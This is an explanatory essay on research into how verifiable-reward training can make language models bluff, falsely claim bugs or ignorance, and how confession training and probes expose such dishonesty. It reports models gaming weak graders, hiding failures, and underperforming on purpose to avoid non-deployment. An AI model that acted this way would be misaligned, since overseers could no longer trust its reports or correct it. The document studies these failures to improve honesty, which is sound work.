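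A single failing input disproves the claim "this program is correct", but no number of passed tests proves it. One of the test programs should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, and the faulty copy uses n − 2 where it needs n − 1. For the fifth term of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, it returns 7 instead of 9. If a model answers "buggy" and supplies this input, a checker can confirm the error, but if the model answers "correct", it has no equivalent proof to supply.

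The answer "correct" receives a reward of b without being checked. The answer "buggy" receives r if its counterexample is valid and nothing if it is invalid. On a faulty program, Bottman and Oblomkov call the answer "correct" a bluff and the answer "buggy" with a counterexample an attempt. They write p for the share of attempts that the checker accepts.

### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

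Suppose GRPO samples eight answers about one faulty program, four of them bluffs and four of them attempts. Let b = 1 and pr = 0.95, so an attempt earns 0.95 on average. The mean reward is then (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.95) / 8 = 0.975. A bluff gains 0.025 and an attempt loses 0.025, and the update makes bluffing slightly more likely. In general, if k of n answers are bluffs, the average advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

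attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

The mix of answers changes how strongly training pushes the model but not in which direction, so honest verdicts should survive training only if pr/b > 1. This is Chow's rule with the roles reversed, since the dishonest answer now gets the guaranteed reward. A developer can also measure p before training by checking a sample of attempts, whereas a model's chance of being right about a single question is hidden.

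These formulas omit standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose r = 1.1 and b = 1. If all four attempts succeed, the rewards differ by only 0.1, but after the division each attempt gets +1 and each bluff −1. If one of the four fails, the attempts average only −0.25, so the division favours attempts in this case. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that it would lower the threshold for one of their models to about 0.77, but they trained without it, so the exact threshold may not hold for ordinary RLVR.

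### The pull from programs that are correct

Half of the programs in the training set have no bug. On these, "correct" is the right answer and "buggy" never earns anything, because no valid counterexample exists. Training on them teaches the model to say "correct", and some of that habit spills over to the faulty programs. With this effect included, an update makes the model more honest on average only if

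p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards the faulty programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull from the correct programs is

κ = s × (W₁ × c) / (W₂ × b),

where W₁ covers the correct programs and W₂ the faulty ones. If h is the chance that the model calls a program buggy, each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over its programs. A program on which the model is evenly split adds 0.25, and one on which it always gives the same verdict adds nothing. The term c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program, which for code is simply b. Finally, s compares how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on faulty ones with how far an update on another faulty program does. If s = 0, the two kinds of program don't affect each other.

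For their main coding model, Bottman and Oblomkov measured s = 0.89 and found W₁ and W₂ almost equal, so κ started at about 0.9. In terms of the plain success rate p, this means pr/b would have to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step. As the model becomes confident in its verdicts on the correct programs, W₁ and κ shrink and the threshold returns to 1. A model trained with pr/b between 1 and 2.1 should therefore bluff more at first and recover later, provided it hasn't stopped making attempts by then.

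The derivation uses averages and assumes small steps, so it predicts the direction of an update but not how long a recovery takes. In one run, the correct programs were removed from training to test their role. With pr/b = 1.25, the early dip disappeared, and the model called every faulty program buggy within 20 steps. By step 30 it called every correct program buggy too.

### Seven tests of the threshold

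Most of the training runs used a logic task that stands in for code. The model gets some facts, some rules and a goal, and has to say whether the goal follows. If the facts are A and B, and the rules are "A and B give C" and "C gives D", then D is derivable. A model can support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that does follow. A program can check both. But Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the verdict on code that no test can confirm.

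They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with proofs two or three levels deep. They also tested versions first trained with a reward only for valid proofs and lists, which raised p. The other conditions used two coding models and a model solving GSM8K problems. A run survived if, at its end, the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60 percent of the underivable or faulty cases, and collapsed if it did so on at most 20 percent. The table lists the ratios pr/b at which every run collapsed or every run survived, showing only those closest to the threshold.

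| Starting model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
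| GSM8K with abstention | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse, even though the prediction has no constant fitted to the results. But the evidence is weaker than seven conditions would suggest, because most entries come from a single run and the gaps for the coding models are wide. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's honest verdicts fell from 66 percent to zero and had recovered only to 39 percent when training ended.

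In the GSM8K condition, the guaranteed reward goes to "I don't know", so a model that collapses to that answer falsely claims ignorance. When the penalty for errors was four times the threshold value, the model abstained on at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem it had solved in eight out of eight tries before training. A reward meant to discourage bluffing can therefore also lead a model to say it doesn't know the answer to problems it can solve.

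### A real checker and a lottery

In two conditions, honesty survived at a ratio below 1 because p rose during training. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them. But bluffs also replace attempts during training, and once the model stops making attempts, it can't improve. Honesty survives if p rises far enough before that happens, which is the race in the preprint's title.

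Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with a control they call a lottery. It gave a reward of r for honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting value of p, whether or not the supporting work was valid. At the start of training, the lottery and the checker gave the same average reward. The researchers ran each four times on the two-level logic task with pr/b = 0.95. Under the checker, honest verdicts fell to between 6 and 48 percent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent after 160 steps. Under the lottery, honest verdicts ended at 1 percent or less in all four runs.

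In the checked runs, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. Very little of the gain came from the model avoiding problems it found hard. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. This favours checked rewards, because it shows that checking can protect honesty even when it doesn't change the average reward at the start.

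Before running the three-level task at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers also recorded a forecast that each checked run had a 4 to 13 percent chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. No checked run survived and every lottery run collapsed, though the checked runs still ended with 20 to 47 percent honest verdicts. The forecast was less accurate about how quickly the checked runs would fall, which happened faster than predicted.

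Very close to the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. Two checked runs at 0.93 looked alike for 30 steps, but after 100 steps one gave honest verdicts 76 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. A developer who trained only once with such a reward could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

### Paying too much for bug reports

If bluffing earns too much reward, the simple remedy is to raise r, the reward for finding bugs. But a large enough r also teaches the model to report bugs that don't exist, because what it learns from faulty programs affects how it judges correct ones, and vice versa. The table shows the percentage of faulty and of correct programs on which each coding model gave the right verdict.

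| pr/b | Qwen2.5-Coder: faulty / correct | Phi-3.5-mini: faulty / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 / 80 | 65 / 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 / 100 | 3 / 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 / 97 | 49 / 94 |
| 2 | 74 / 79 | 66 / 78 |
| 3 | 93 / 45 | 87 / 52 |

The test set contains as many faulty programs as correct ones, so the Qwen model's overall accuracy was 73 percent before training, 76.5 percent at a ratio of 2 and 69 percent at a ratio of 3. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from measurements on the starting models that the harm would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. The false bug reports never earned any reward, so a model can learn to make false claims as a side effect of being rewarded for true ones.

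Training against sycophancy can have a similar side effect. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts, and the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5 to 51.5 percent.

The race suggests a schedule that avoids both a collapse and lasting excess reward. The developer first sets a high reward for checked attempts, so that p rises, and then lowers it once the improved model's pr/b is above 1. On the two-level task, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then at 0.95 gave honest verdicts at least 89 percent of the time after the cut. On the three-level task, the researchers used the extra training that rewards only valid work as the first phase. It raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, so the reward that had given a ratio of 0.92 now gave 1.07. Three runs from this improved model stayed at least 67 percent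 honest, whereas models trained at the lower reward from the beginning fell to between 4 and 15 percent before partly recovering.

The scheduled models trained for longer in total, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. The schedule is also unnecessary where a program can check every claim. On the logic task, rewarding only valid proofs and lists kept models at least 90 percent honest throughout. But for code, never rewarding the answer "correct" would leave the model with no incentive to give that answer, even for programs without a bug.

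### What the collapsed models still represented

A model that calls everything derivable might have lost the ability to tell which goals are derivable, in which case it would be wrong but honest. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the two-level model before reinforcement learning. The probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written a verdict, and classified 99 percent of held-out problems correctly. Each underivable problem was a copy of a derivable one with a single term replaced in one rule, so the probe couldn't rely on problem length or the number of rules.

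They then applied the same probe, without refitting it, to ten models that had collapsed. It still scored a randomly chosen derivable problem above a randomly chosen underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time. But underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13 in these models, compared with between −9 and −18 in the models that stayed honest. These scores were still well below those of the derivable problems, which averaged +22 to +27. Because the probe's original cutoff counted any positive score as "derivable", it misclassified 55 to 98 percent of the underivable problems in the collapsed models.

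The ranking suggests that the models still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it, which is how Bottman and Oblomkov interpret the result. The shift in scores complicates this interpretation, because if the old cutoff still separates what a model represents as true from what it represents as false, the models had come to represent most of the false claims as true. The probe may also have been detecting the verdict a model was about to give. Before training, the model nearly always gave the right verdict on these problems, so a probe fitted then couldn't distinguish the truth from the upcoming verdict.

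Either way, the collapsed models could still distinguish the two kinds of problem. One checked run fell to 6 percent honest verdicts at step 80 and was back at 81 percent by step 120, which would be surprisingly fast if the model had to relearn the task. But nobody changed the signal that the probe had found to see whether the verdict changed too, so the result doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it.

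On the three-level task, the probe was only 90 percent accurate before training, and after a collapse it ranked problems correctly 90 to 95 percent of the time. The researchers didn't probe the coding models or the GSM8K model, but they cite two related studies. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can damage a model's tendency to say "I don't know" while a probe fitted beforehand still separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that after RLVR on code, task-specific probes could identify cheating, but general deception probes did much worse. An intact internal signal is therefore of limited use to a developer who doesn't know which false claim to look for.

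The largest model in the study had 3.8 billion parameters, and no run lasted longer than 200 steps. The researchers also designed the reward to favor bluffs. They chose not to run hidden tests that would have exposed every faulty program, so that each faulty program would represent a bug that ordinary tests miss. They had not yet released their code and data. The study shows that a reward can break premise 5 and under what conditions, but it can't show how often the rewards used for commercial models meet those conditions.

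### Paying separately for an honest account

If a model can still tell that its answer was false, a developer could leave the reward for the answer unchanged and separately reward the model for admitting the falsehood. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, which produced the confessing version of GPT-5 mentioned earlier. After answering, the model is asked to confess. It lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

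ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used confession training a quarter of the time and kept its examples separate from the ordinary ones. The separation matters because reducing a model's reward when it admits cheating can teach it to stop admitting it. The newsletter warns that confessions could lose their value if developers used them to train away the bad behaviour.

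The judge that scores confessions has no access to the truth either, so a model could try to deceive it too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so that tricking the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie may again work 50 percent of the time, but a model that cheated can point to the exact line where it did so, which the judge can easily confirm. If an honest confession convinces the judge 90 percent of the time, it is 1.8 times as likely to succeed as a lie.

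OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak judge for both answers and confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote an opening sentence of 11 words and put "(12)" after it. The judge was bad at counting, and it missed more of these failures in the answers as training went on. The confessions improved at the same time, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it wasn't simply confessing to everything.

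Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, it doesn't show how often the model confessed when it misbehaved. A model that misbehaved in 44 percent of cases and confessed in nine-tenths of those would get the same figure as one that misbehaved in 4.4 percent and never confessed. More usefully, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* also reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations.

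OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as the model not noticing its mistake. Confessions can therefore expose dishonesty but do little about ignorance or misplaced confidence. They also don't change the original answer, so a user who never asks for a confession gets only the false claim.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it became much more likely to say so plainly instead of saying that it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, giving it a reason to fail on purpose. In many of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

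The argument that honesty earns more reward is weakest for subtle misconduct. Suppose a judge would overlook an omission 99 percent of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation 5 percent of the time. Silence then earns an average reward of 0.99 and honesty 0.95, so training favours silence. A model that can predict what its judge will overlook resembles the human-belief simulator, except that it predicts a judge of confessions rather than the people watching the vault. OpenAI's word-counting task doesn't test this, because anyone can check a word count once the model has pointed to the sentence.

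Because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confession, training for honest confessions could also change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters switched off while the model writes its ordinary answer. It also describes earlier work in which models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and then became more willing to admit to hidden goals, so honest reporting can spread to cases outside the training.

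It remains unclear whether a confession reflects what the model believed when it answered. The model has access to the internal states that produced its answer, and confessions worked even when it had answered without any written reasoning. But a model could also write an accurate confession by checking its answer for faults, as an outside reviewer would. Barak and colleagues propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. If both were equally accurate, that would suggest that the model was reviewing the text and that its confessions revealed little about its earlier beliefs.
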